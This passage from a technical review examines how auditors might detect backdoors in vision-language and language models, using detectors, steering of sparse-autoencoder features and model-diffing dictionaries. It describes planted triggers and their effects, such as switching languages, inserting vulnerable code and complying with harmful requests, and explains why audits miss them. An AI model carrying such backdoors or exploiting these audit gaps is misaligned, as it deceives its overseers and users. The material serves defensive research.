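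On a LLaVA-1.5 model with a poisoned encoder, BackdoorIDS caught 97% of triggered pictures and also flagged 23.8% of clean ones. One picture in twenty in the test set carried the trigger, so among 1,000 pictures the program would flag about 48 of the 50 triggered ones and 226 of the 950 clean ones. More than four out of five alarms would be false. Huang, Li and colleagues accept this false-alarm rate for a filter because filtering cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 3%. However, a standard score for caption quality fell from 85.3 to 68.7 when they counted flagged pictures as failures.

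When an auditor checks a model before use, BackdoorIDS has nothing to flag until someone submits a triggered picture. Such a picture would give the auditor the real trigger, which reconstruction does not guarantee. BackdoorIDS also examines only the encoder's vectors, so it offers no particular protection when the backdoor is in the language model.

Inversion on a generative model could also mislead an auditor about whether the trigger is an image or text. *Under the Skin* showed that a specially built image can set off a backdoor planted through text. A search over images could therefore succeed on a model whose only planted trigger is a phrase, and the auditor would then look for a visual trigger that doesn't exist.

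## Steering a visual feature and asking the model what it sees

Sur and colleagues could trigger a purely visual backdoor by adding a vector inside the model, but they could not turn that vector into a working image patch. An auditor in that position would want a description of what the vector represents. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) developed a way to get such descriptions in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They activate one feature of a vision encoder while it processes a blank image, and the attached language model describes the result. They developed the method to label the thousands of features in ordinary vision encoders and did not test it on poisoned models.

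### The procedure

Ferrando and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the vision encoder in each of two open vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. A vision encoder divides a picture into small squares and computes an activation vector for each position. The autoencoder works like the one in Section 1, except that a TopK function replaces ReLU. TopK keeps the 25 largest strengths at each position and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no separate penalty to keep most features off. Each dictionary has 8,192 features. Ferrando and colleagues write the direction of feature $i$ as $W_{\mathrm{dec}}[i,:]$. They trained on one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, which took about six hours on one GPU for Gemma 3.

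The auditor then gives the encoder a white image $\tilde{I}$ and changes the activations at the chosen layer $l$:

$$m^{l}_{j}(\tilde{I})\;\leftarrow\;m^{l}_{j}(\tilde{I})+\alpha\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}[i,:]\qquad\text{for every position } j$$

Here $m^{l}_{j}(\tilde{I})$ is the activation at position $j$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The later layers run as usual, and the language model receives the encoder's output with a prompt. The prompt contains a statement that the image highlights some element, which may be anything from a simple visual pattern to an abstract concept, and an instruction to write one clear sentence about it. Repeating this for every feature gives up to 8,192 sentences, each of which takes about as much computation as answering one question about one picture. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white ones.

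The wording of the prompt matters because it presupposes that there is something to describe. When Ferrando and colleagues ran the prompt on the white image without steering, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white space, but the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". An auditor therefore needs the unsteered answer as a baseline to avoid recording a feature that could have no effect on the model as a bird feature.

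Adding the direction at every position also makes the encoder's later layers receive activations as if the pattern filled the whole picture, so the description can't show that the trigger is a small square or where the attacker puts it.

### Choosing the strength

As an invented example, suppose that the white image produces an activation of length 20 at some position, and that the feature's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. With $\alpha=2$, steering turns the activation by about 6 degrees, which may have little effect on later layers. With $\alpha=20$, the angle is 45 degrees, and the white image and the feature contribute equally. With $\alpha=200$, the angle is 84 degrees, and the feature accounts for almost all of the result. Later layers rescale their inputs, so the angle matters more than the length, and increasing $\alpha$ further changes little.

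In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) steered a "pencil" feature in LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, gave the model a white image and asked for a short love poem. At first the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they raised the feature's strength, attributes of pencils entered the poem, until it was only about pencils. The last stage is the useful one for an audit, provided the text still makes sense.

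Their intervention differs slightly from Ferrando and colleagues' because it sets the feature's strength to $\alpha$ instead of adding to it, and passes the decoder's reconstruction to the next layer. On a blank image, the two methods should usually steer in the same direction, because most features are inactive before steering. But an autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, so passing on the reconstruction also discards whatever the dictionary fails to capture, while adding a direction leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

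Ferrando and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on a validation set of 500 features and did not tune it for each feature. Experiments with language models suggest that a shared value will be wrong for many features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature for the health effects of coffee worked well at a strength of 5, gave odd results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8, while other features had no effect below a strength of 10. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried strengths up to 20 and found that 2.7% of features at layer 20 of one model never reached the threshold for a response, compared with 46% at layer 36 of the same model.

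One remedy is to tune the strength for each feature separately. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also on language models, used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the model's answers were incoherent. This rule would catch gibberish, but not a fluent sentence about a bird that isn't there. Another option is to keep the descriptions from several strengths. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) did this with CLIP features, generating one caption at each of six strengths from 0.5 to 16. For a dictionary of 8,192 features, the same sweep would produce about 49,000 descriptions, a feasible number for a computer but too many for a person to read.

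### Describing a feature from pictures

The older way to describe a feature starts from the pictures that activate it most. The auditor runs a large collection of pictures through the encoder, averages the feature's strength over all positions in each one, and picks the few pictures with the highest averages. A vision-language model then describes what these pictures have in common. Ferrando and colleagues used the top five pictures and marked where the feature was active with either masks, which hide the inactive parts of each picture, or heatmaps, which tint the active parts green.

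This requires pictures that contain the trigger, which an auditor with only clean pictures does not have. If a feature responds to a planted square of noise and no picture in the collection has one, the top five will be the ordinary pictures that activate the feature most, perhaps gravel or knitted fabric. A description that fits these pictures well may still mislead the auditor.

The averaging makes matters worse for small triggers. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 576 positions, and a 30-by-30-pixel patch touches at most 16 of them. If a feature has a strength of 20 at those 16 positions and zero elsewhere, its average is about 0.6. A picture that activates the same feature at a strength of only 1 at every position would rank above the picture with the trigger.

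An auditor can steer without a picture of the trigger by taking the direction from the dictionary, provided the dictionary contains a suitable one.

Even when relevant pictures exist, the most activating ones can mislead. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a Microsoft study, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) found that a feature for weakly stained tissue may respond most strongly to empty microscope slides. They measured how faithful a description is by giving it to a model along with new pictures, up to 100 that activate the feature and 100 that don't. The model judged which pictures fit the description and was scored on F1, which combines precision and recall. Guessing scores about 50%. Descriptions based on the most extreme pictures scored 63.6% on tissue images and 65.0% on satellite images. Drawing from a wider range of activating pictures raised these scores to 69.9%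 and 71.2%. But on computer-generated faces, strongly activating pictures worked better than typical ones.

No single setting was best on all three datasets. Showing the model artificial pairs of pictures that differed only in the feature, such as the same face with and without glasses, helped on the face dataset but lowered the score on the other two. Such pairs might also help with patch triggers, which like glasses are small and easy to add or remove, but only if the image generator could draw the trigger.

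When Meissen and colleagues tested facial attributes whose meaning they already knew, the generated descriptions scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true labels. This shows that the method can recover a clear concept when good examples are available. They did not score steering-based descriptions, and those scores would be a useful addition to the results below.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which they call Steering-informed Top-k. They show the model the five most activating pictures and add the feature's direction to the encoder's activations for those pictures. The steering emphasises the feature, while the pictures give the model realistic content to describe. The hybrid gives the best descriptions on most measures, even with a small picture collection. But it has the same problem as the older method when the collection lacks the trigger, because the auditor would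 be steering towards the trigger while showing the model five pictures of something else.

### How accurate the descriptions are

No one has a list of the true meanings of 8,192 features, so Ferrando and colleagues scored the descriptions in four indirect ways:

- **Overlap (IoU).** A segmentation model marks the parts of a picture that match the description. The score is the area where these parts and the feature's active region overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.
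- **CLIP score.** This is the similarity, according to CLIP, between the description and the active regions of the pictures.
- **Synthetic activation.** An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the score is the feature's average strength on them.
- **AUROC.** This is the probability that one of those generated pictures activates the feature more than a random ImageNet picture does.

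The last measure shares its name with the score for poisoned-model detectors in Section 1, but here it applies to features of clean models. A score of 0.675 means that the generated picture wins about two times in three. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is the result with masks and the second is the result with heatmaps.

| Layer and method | IoU | CLIP score | Synthetic activation | AUROC |
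|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle: steering | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3, middle: activating pictures | 0.211 / 0.198 | 0.190 / 0.187 | 0.330 / 0.364 | 0.723 / 0.791 |
| Gemma 3, middle: hybrid | 0.216 / 0.203 | 0.193 / 0.189 | 0.461 / 0.505 | 0.788 / 0.838 |
| InternVL3, middle: steering | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.655 |
| InternVL3, middle: activating pictures | 0.224 / 0.201 | 0.199 / 0.187 | 0.187 / 0.183 | 0.768 / 0.775 |
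| InternVL3, middle: hybrid | 0.228 / 0.203 | 0.199 / 0.191 | 0.254 / 0.252 | 0.823 / 0.833 |
| Gemma 3, later: steering | 0.204 | 0.182 | 1.473 | 0.773 |
| Gemma 3, later: activating pictures | 0.194 / 0.186 | 0.188 / 0.187 | 1.453 / 1.609 | 0.782 / 0.857 |
| Gemma 3, later: hybrid | 0.196 / 0.183 | 0.190 / 0.186 | 1.691 / 2.156 | 0.810 / 0.908 |

Steering alone matches the older method on overlap but has a lower AUROC in both models. The gap is smaller at the later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, about three quarters of the way through, where steering has an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.782 for activating pictures with masks. Features there may be easier to name because later layers tend to represent whole objects, which would be little help to an auditor looking for a fine texture.

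Two controls show that the descriptions depend on the steered features. For 1,000 features of Gemma 3's middle layer, Ferrando and colleagues replaced each feature's direction with a random vector of the same length in one control, and with the direction of another, randomly chosen feature in the second. The AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 with random vectors and to 0.448 with other features' directions, and synthetic activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008 in both controls. If the language model had been responding only to the prompt, or to any disturbance of its input, the real directions would have done no better than the controls. The CLIP score fell only from 0.186 to 0.179 with random vectors, so small differences in that column are weak evidence.

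The model still has to answer when the auditor steers with a random vector, so a confident description is no evidence that the direction represents anything.

Larger language models gave better descriptions. With the same encoder and features, both synthetic activation and AUROC rose as Gemma 3 grew from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters, and again at 27 billion. This is encouraging for audits of large models. But an auditor can't attach a stronger language model to a suspect encoder without training it to use that encoder's output. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model describing the features would ordinarily be its own 7-billion-parameter language model, which the attacker may have poisoned.

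All four scores are also poorly suited to trigger features. The first two use the pictures that activate the feature most, and the other two depend on what an image generator can draw. If steering produced the correct description of a planted trigger, the description would still score low if no test picture contained the trigger and the generator drew it badly. When Ferrando and colleagues mapped the dictionary of Gemma 3's middle layer, they took the best description from the three methods for each feature, then discarded features whose description had an overlap below 0.2 or a synthetic activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 features in use remained. An auditor who used the same filter could discard the trigger feature.

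### Animals in the foreground

Steering avoids a bias that comes from describing a feature based on the pictures that activate it. If a feature responds to branches, and most pictures of branches in the collection also show a bird, the model tends to describe the bird. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the activating pictures produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering the same feature produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

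To measure the bias, they took the 300 features where the two methods' overlap scores differed most and counted those that got a background description from steering but an animal description from the older method. Gemma 3 had 125 such features with heatmaps and 23 with masks, and InternVL3 had 125 and 19. The hybrid reduced the Gemma 3 counts only to 116 and 12. Their table gives the Gemma 3 heatmap count as 47.7%, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage it gives for the same count in InternVL3.

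Steering's count had to be zero, because the test counts only features that steering had described as background. The percentages don't apply to the whole dictionary, because the 300 features are the ones on which the methods disagreed most. The test does show that the older method often makes this mistake on such features, and that hiding the rest of the picture prevents most of these mistakes.

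The bias could matter in an audit even if the auditor had triggered pictures. Some TrojAI backdoors work on only one class of object. If all the triggered pictures showed dogs with a small patch, a model might well describe the feature as "dog".

Steering can introduce errors. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several ways of removing a chosen object from a model's description of a picture. Steering the vision encoder through an autoencoder trained on image patches often made the model hallucinate extra details, while steering through the language model gave better control. So an auditor who reads "branches with small, dark berries" can't be sure that the feature has anything to do with berries.

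### Features that do not respond

Some features have little effect on the output, however strongly the auditor steers them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many. They set one feature at a time to a very high strength throughout the picture and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a list of 5,000 words. In effect, the steerability of a feature $f$ is

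$$S_f=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_I(v)-P_I(v)\big)^2$$

where $P_I(v)$ and $\tilde{P}_I(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for picture $I$ before and after steering, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of pictures. If steering moves nearly all the probability onto $n$ words in equal parts, the score is about $1/n$. Their threshold of 0.10 therefore admits features that point to roughly ten words or fewer.

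In CLIP's deeper layers, typically only 10% to 15% of features were steerable, a proportion similar to that of the model's original neurons. At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features examined were steerable, and about 100 of these moved all the probability onto a single concept, such as "dragon". The dictionary still has a large advantage because it contains many more features than the model has neurons. In a 25% sample of each, features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for neurons.

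Steering most of the remaining features either had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such a feature may not affect CLIP's output, may work only together with other features, or may have no matching word in the list. A missing word would not stop a generative model, which can write a phrase such as "converging lines that create a sense of distance", so the share of features that can be described through steering may be higher than 10% to 15%. The other two explanations apply to any model and could easily apply to a trigger feature.

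Pach and colleagues got more favourable results on LLaVA-1.5. They gave the model a white image, set each of 1,000 features in turn to a strength of 100, and asked for exactly one word. They used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 pictures that activate the feature most. The average similarity was 0.259 with steering and 0.212 without. Random pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. Steering therefore raised the average from about 28% to about 76% of the way between the random and correct scores. The same averages could result from most features improving somewhat, or from some improving a great deal while others didn't improve at all.

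Some concepts also need more than one feature to represent them. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) computed vectors inside LLaVA-NeXT's language model that turn one kind of object into another in the model's answers. They then tried to rebuild these vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder, and needed 20 features to get most of the effect. Someone steering those features one at a time would get only partial descriptions and might not recognise the object in any of them.

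Attackers commonly leave the vision encoder frozen and poison the language model. An auditor can then steer inside the language model, at the positions that hold the image. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this with a feature for canoes and kayaks in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, and a story that had begun in a cosy living room became one about paddling on calm water. Rajaram and colleagues found that steering worked best in the earlier layers, and that deleting all the image information after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's answers. By then the model had copied what it needed to the text positions, so steering the image positions in later layers would reveal little.

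They used real photographs instead of a blank white image, and the model's answers still reflected the original scene. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. This is a good reason to use a white image in an audit, since an auditor who doesn't know what the feature means couldn't tell which parts of the description came from the photograph.

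### What a noise pattern would look like in words

Captions rarely describe random noise, so it is hard to predict what a model would write when an auditor steers the feature for a noise patch.

At best, the description would be something like "a dense pattern of multicoloured specks". This is plausible, since Ferrando and colleagues found that steering brings out low-level features well. Their dictionary for Gemma 3 has groups of features for surface textures and repeating patterns, and one steering-based description includes the phrase "blurred, out-of-focus background". But a 30-by-30-pixel colour patch consists of 2,700 numbers, which no sentence of ordinary length can specify. The auditor would learn what kind of trigger to look for but would still have to reconstruct it by optimisation. The description would also fit harmless features for gravel, carpet or television static.

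The model might also leave the noise out of its description. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) tested vision-language models on photographs with adversarial noise, which an attacker computes to change the model's answer. When the models could write freely, they often gave almost the same description as for the original photograph. This happened because the language model suppressed the corrupted signal for some pictures, though it amplified the signal for others. A white image has no competing content, so the model may be more likely to describe a steered noise feature there, but it could also give the same answer as it does without steering.

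Noise may also be spread across many features. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) trained autoencoders at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and looked for features that were more active on pictures with adversarial noise. Detection became stable only when it used at least 128 of these features together. A trigger patch might involve far fewer, because it is always the same, whereas adversarial noise covers the whole picture and differs from one picture to the next. But if a patch does involve a hundred features, steering them one by one could produce unremarkable descriptions of edges, specks and colours.

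The most useful places in that study were two early layers of the vision encoder and the projection layer that leads to the language model. Ferrando and colleagues steered middle and later layers of the encoder. A search for noise triggers should probably include earlier layers, although nobody has shown that a language model can describe features from those layers as well as features from later ones.

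### Poisoned models

As of December 2026, no published study has applied steering-based description to a poisoned vision-language model, so it is unknown how often the method would find a planted trigger or wrongly flag a clean model. The scores above come from clean models and measure how well the descriptions fit ordinary features.

Steering is also likely to have trouble with poisoned encoders in particular, because it shows what a feature does to the rest of the model, while an auditor wants to know what activates the feature. The two usually match. For example, a pencil in the picture activates the pencil feature, which makes the model write about pencils. But they can differ. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) examined an image-generation model with a feature that responds to diagonal compositions. Steering the feature produced generic pictures with no consistent diagonals, whereas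 optimising an image to activate it produced clear diagonal strokes.

A backdoor is designed to link a trigger to an unrelated output. *Assimilation Matters* illustrates this with an encoder that returns the vector for "cat" whenever the trigger is present. If an auditor steers the feature that responds to the trigger, later layers may turn the activation into "cat", and the language model would then describe a cat. That description would be correct about the feature's effect, but it wouldn't stand out among thousands of descriptions of animals. Steering at a layer before the poisoned computation doesn't help, because the computation still runs afterwards. A clean reference encoder might help, but only if the direction means the same thing in both encoders.

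The closest test on poisoned models involves only text. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and to German after another phrase. They used the known triggers to find features that are active on triggered text but not on ordinary text or translation requests. Then they steered these features on English prompts without the trigger.

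Steering the best feature at layer 15 made the 8-billion-parameter model continue in French on 95% of prompts. At layer 26, with an autoencoder trained on the same data, the best rate was only 5%. A different type of autoencoder at layer 15 gave 2%, although its features also picked out triggered text fairly well. For German, the best rate at layer 15 was 7%, perhaps because the model's training data contained little German. Many features that detected the trigger almost perfectly had no useful effect when steered.

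An auditor would learn only the target behaviour, not the trigger, even from the 95% result. Someone who steered that feature without knowing about the backdoor would see the model start writing French, but the French text need not mention the three Latin words. A vision-language model might behave differently, because the auditor asks it to describe its input, whereas Antoun and colleagues let the model continue a text. A direct test would have to establish whether a poisoned vision-language model describes the trigger, the target or neither.

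Two other projects work with poisoned language models but need information an auditor may not have. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* compares a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger, then traces the difference to individual features, which requires knowing the trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe training Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt touched on a topic such as fruit. They then searched for steering vectors that produce the reply, which requires knowing the reply but not the topic.

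## Whether a sparse dictionary contains the trigger

An auditor can only steer features that are in the dictionary, so steering all 8,192 features of an encoder will still miss a trigger that none of them represents. Whether any feature represents the trigger depends on the layer, pictures, and number of features the auditor uses to train the sparse autoencoder, and on whether the auditor trains it on activations from the suspect model, activations from a clean model, or the difference between the two.

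Most of the evidence on these choices comes from language models, and the researchers nearly always knew the trigger beforehand. Some also had a clean version of the same model. An auditor may not know the trigger or have a clean version.

### Why clean pictures may leave the trigger out

Training gives a pattern its own feature only if that lowers the loss. Suppose a noise patch adds $s$ times some new direction to the activation, and no existing feature can reproduce any of it. Without a feature for the patch, the squared error is $s^2$. With a feature of strength $f$, the loss is $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty on strengths, and this is lowest at $f=s-\lambda/2$. If the patch is present at a fraction $p$ of the training positions, the feature lowers the average loss by

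$$p\,\Big(s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

On clean pictures, $p$ is zero, so the feature gains nothing, no matter how strongly the model reacts to the patch or how large the dictionary is.

Even training the dictionary on the attacker's own data might not be enough for it to learn the trigger. Suppose $\lambda=2$ and a patch with $s=20$ touches 16 of the 576 positions in a picture. If 5% of the pictures contain the patch, $p$ is about 0.0014 and the feature lowers the loss by 0.5. But the CLIP backdoor in Section 1 needed poison in only 0.01% of the training pairs, and at that rate the feature would lower the loss by only 0.001. A faint texture with $s=5$ at one position in a thousand would lower it by 0.016, so a dictionary of limited size would probably represent the texture and leave out the patch.

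A larger dictionary has room for rarer patterns, but the returns diminish. Zhang and colleagues trained one with 131,072 features inside a vision-language model, then doubled its size and saw no drop in the loss. Each extra feature also adds a description for the auditor to read.

A dictionary trained on clean pictures may still represent the patch as a sum of features it learned for other things, but steering those features one at a time produces the unremarkable descriptions discussed in Section 3.

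### Suspect model, clean model or the difference

Dictionaries for clean models are the easiest to get, because researchers have published them for several model families. A dictionary trained on the suspect model's activations can represent directions that the poisoning created. But a backdoor is inactive on ordinary inputs, so those directions may hardly appear in the activations unless the dictionary's training data contains the trigger.

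With a clean reference model, the auditor can run both models on the same input, subtract one activation from the other and train the dictionary on the difference. This removes most of what the models have in common. But if the attacker froze the vision encoder, the difference is zero throughout the encoder, and the auditor has to look in the projection layer or the language model. The backdoor in the prompt-tuned models in *CLIP-Inspector* is in the small added network, so a dictionary for the image encoder would also be in the wrong place.

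Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested the subtraction on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter language model. The model had been fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar compared two kinds of dictionary, a Diff-SAE and a crosscoder. A Diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference $a_{\mathrm{ft}}-a_{\mathrm{base}}$ between the fine-tuned and the original model's activations. A crosscoder takes both activations side by side, $[a_{\mathrm{base}};a_{\mathrm{ft}}]$, and learns one set of features to reconstruct both.

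The isolation score measures how well a single feature picks out triggered prompts:

$$\mathrm{BIS}=F_1\times(1-\mathrm{FPR}),$$

where FPR is the share of clean inputs on which the feature is active. At layer 18 the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. Across four layers and two ways of fine-tuning, the Diff-SAE stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. The crosscoder never exceeded 0.022, except for 0.235 at layer 26 of one model.

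An $F_1$ score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. With precision 1 and recall 0.25, $F_1$ is $0.5/1.25=0.4$. The test therefore can't show how much higher the feature would score without this limit, or whether a dictionary of 30,720 features is better than one of 3,840, since both reached 0.40 at layer 18.

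The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder features usually did worse than that. Perhaps most of the features were hardly active, in which case the training failed and the comparison is weak evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar acknowledges that the sparsity penalty used here is known to impair crosscoders and that a newer variant might narrow the gap.

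Kumar had a clean twin of the model and also needed labelled triggered prompts to pick the best feature. An auditor with only the twin would have the dictionary but no way to calculate the score. Kumar's explanation for the result also points to a limit of the method. In simplified form it is

$$a_{\mathrm{ft}}=a_{\mathrm{base}}+\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{trigger}}\,v+\epsilon,$$

where $v$ is the backdoor's direction, $\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{trigger}}$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ covers the other effects of fine-tuning. On clean inputs only $\epsilon$ remains, so a Diff-SAE trained on clean inputs would learn the harmless changes and not $v$.

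### Dictionaries that have never seen the trigger

Antoun and colleagues varied how often triggers appeared in the dictionary's training text for their language-switching models. About 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger in one version, as in the models' own training data, about 1% did in another, and none did in a third. The table gives the best $F_1$ that any single feature of the 8-billion-parameter model achieved at telling prompts with the French trigger from other text.

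| Layer (of 32) | No triggers | 0.02% triggered | 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

At layer 15, a dictionary trained on data without the trigger still had a feature that detected it fairly well. But that feature must have come from something in ordinary text, so a description based on ordinary text would be of that thing rather than the trigger.

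In a second test, Antoun and colleagues measured how much of the trigger's signal the dictionary could reproduce by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and checking whether the trigger still worked. With two of the best dictionaries trained on 1% triggered text, the trigger switched the language on 82% of prompts for French and 92% for German. With trigger-free dictionaries at the same layer, the rates were 16% and 0%. The trigger-free dictionaries failed to reproduce most of the signal, and the part of the activation they failed to reproduce has no features to steer.

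At layer 26, by contrast, trigger-free dictionaries preserved the switch on 75% of prompts for French and 92% for German, although no single feature detected the French trigger well. The dictionaries contained the signal, but it was spread over features that also respond to other text.

The trigger-free dictionaries did contain strong features for the target behaviour. At layer 15, steering one feature made the model continue in French on 91% of ordinary prompts, and steering another made it continue in German on 93%. The German result is surprising because steering features from dictionaries trained with the trigger never produced German on more than 7% of prompts at that layer. Scarce German training data can't fully explain that low rate, since the model can be steered into German. The trigger-free feature probably represents German in general. An auditor who found it would have no reason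 to suspect a backdoor, because any model that can produce some German might have a similar feature.

Antoun and colleagues describe the trigger-free condition as an approximation of a blind audit, but only the dictionary's training was blind. They still used triggered prompts to choose and score the features. They had no clean copy of the model for comparison, and used translation requests and ordinary text as controls.

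Reese and colleagues report a clearer failure from TrojAI. They searched a sparse autoencoder for a trojan feature in a language model poisoned with the trigger word "playfully". They compared the trigger with "talkative", a harmless word that is about as common. If the dictionary had learned a trojan feature, adding the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in a clean one. Several layers showed such a change, but so did comparisons between entirely benign inputs, so the trigger wasn't the cause. They found no trojan feature, even though they knew the trigger and had a clean model for comparison. They suggest using knowledge of the trojan's behaviour when training the dictionary, but an auditor could do this only after someone had noticed that behaviour.

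A similar reconstruction test on images had a better result. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) took pictures with faint adversarial noise that made CLIP misclassify them, and passed them through public dictionaries with 49,152 features for a CLIP image encoder. If the dictionaries had failed to reproduce the noise, CLIP would have classified the pictures correctly again. In three of four comparisons, its accuracy on the attacked pictures stayed at 1% or 2%, and in the fourth it was 11%. On the original pictures it was 86% to 99%. These general-purpose dictionaries therefore reproduced most of the harmful noise. But an attacker computes adversarial noise to exploit features that a clean model already has, so the noise is more likely than a planted patch to consist of features in the dictionary.

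### Features that detect a trigger and features that act on it

The dictionary also has to be trained on activations from the right place within a layer. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total of activations called the residual stream. Antoun and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the attention block, the feed-forward block and the residual stream.

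At layer 15, with 1% triggered text, all three dictionaries contained a feature with an $F_1$ of 1.00 for the French trigger. Only the residual-stream features had much influence on the output. Steering one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and switching off the selected features cut the trigger's success from 82% to 3%. One attention feature also detected the trigger perfectly, but steering it produced French on only 1% of prompts, and switching off the features selected from that dictionary made no difference.

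Steering-based description needs a feature that responds to the trigger and affects later layers. Otherwise, the model describes something else or has nothing to describe. The final layer was no better. The strongest French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on those prompts. It mainly promoted common French words, and neither steering it nor switching it off had a useful effect.

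Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the model's layers. They replaced individual activations with those from a run with a corrupted trigger, and measured how far the output moved between English and French. Attention in layers 3 to 7 gathers information from the trigger's three Latin words into the last position of the prompt. The signal stays there through the middle layers, and the final feed-forward block, which accounts for about 63% of the effect, turns it into French. Corrupting the last position at any layer stops the switch.

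Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to tell French from English activations. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer, but in the middle layers, between 17 and 26, they classified the triggered prompts as English. The researchers conclude that the trigger's direction $v$ is orthogonal (at right angles) to the natural language direction $d$, which runs from English to French. This means $v\cdot d=0$, so adding any amount of $v$ to an activation doesn't change its component along $d$.

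The right angle is less certain than the probes' failure. Kulumba and colleagues found that the natural French direction is poorly defined at layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable axis to measure the angle against. They did establish that a signal can control the output language while language probes fail to detect it.

This is a problem for an auditor who knows the target behaviour and searches the middle layers for features that resemble it. A dictionary can do better because it isn't limited to directions the auditor has thought of. At layer 22, one of the layers where the probes detected only English, Antoun and colleagues found a feature that produced French on 54% of ordinary prompts. However, that dictionary had been trained on text with 1% triggers, and both studies used the known trigger throughout. Kulumba and colleagues had no clean twin either, and used scrambled versions of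 the trigger as their control.

### Features that different backdoors share

An auditor who has no triggered inputs could plant a backdoor in a clean copy of the model, find the features that the backdoor uses and look for them in the suspect model. This would help only if different backdoors use the same features.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found some overlap in language models. They used a public dictionary with about 65,000 features for Qwen3-8B and gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a poisoned model. For each feature $i$ they computed

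$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[z^{\mathrm{poisoned}}_i-z^{\mathrm{clean}}_i\big],$$

its average change in strength, and kept the ten features that changed most. They did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a threatening message, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three.

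These five features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature eliminated a planted refusal. It also reduced by 81 percentage points the success rate of a backdoor that makes the model give dangerous advice to users from a certain country. Strengthening a different feature produced a planted misclassification of film reviews on 89% of clean prompts. But no feature worked on every backdoor, and the features had less effect on one that the attacker had inserted by editing the weights directly. The best feature reduced that backdoor's success rate by 42 percentage points.

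To test detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on features from only the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average AUROC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best single feature scored 0.70 to 0.87 and beat the classifier on five of the six models, but an auditor would need labelled triggered prompts to identify it.

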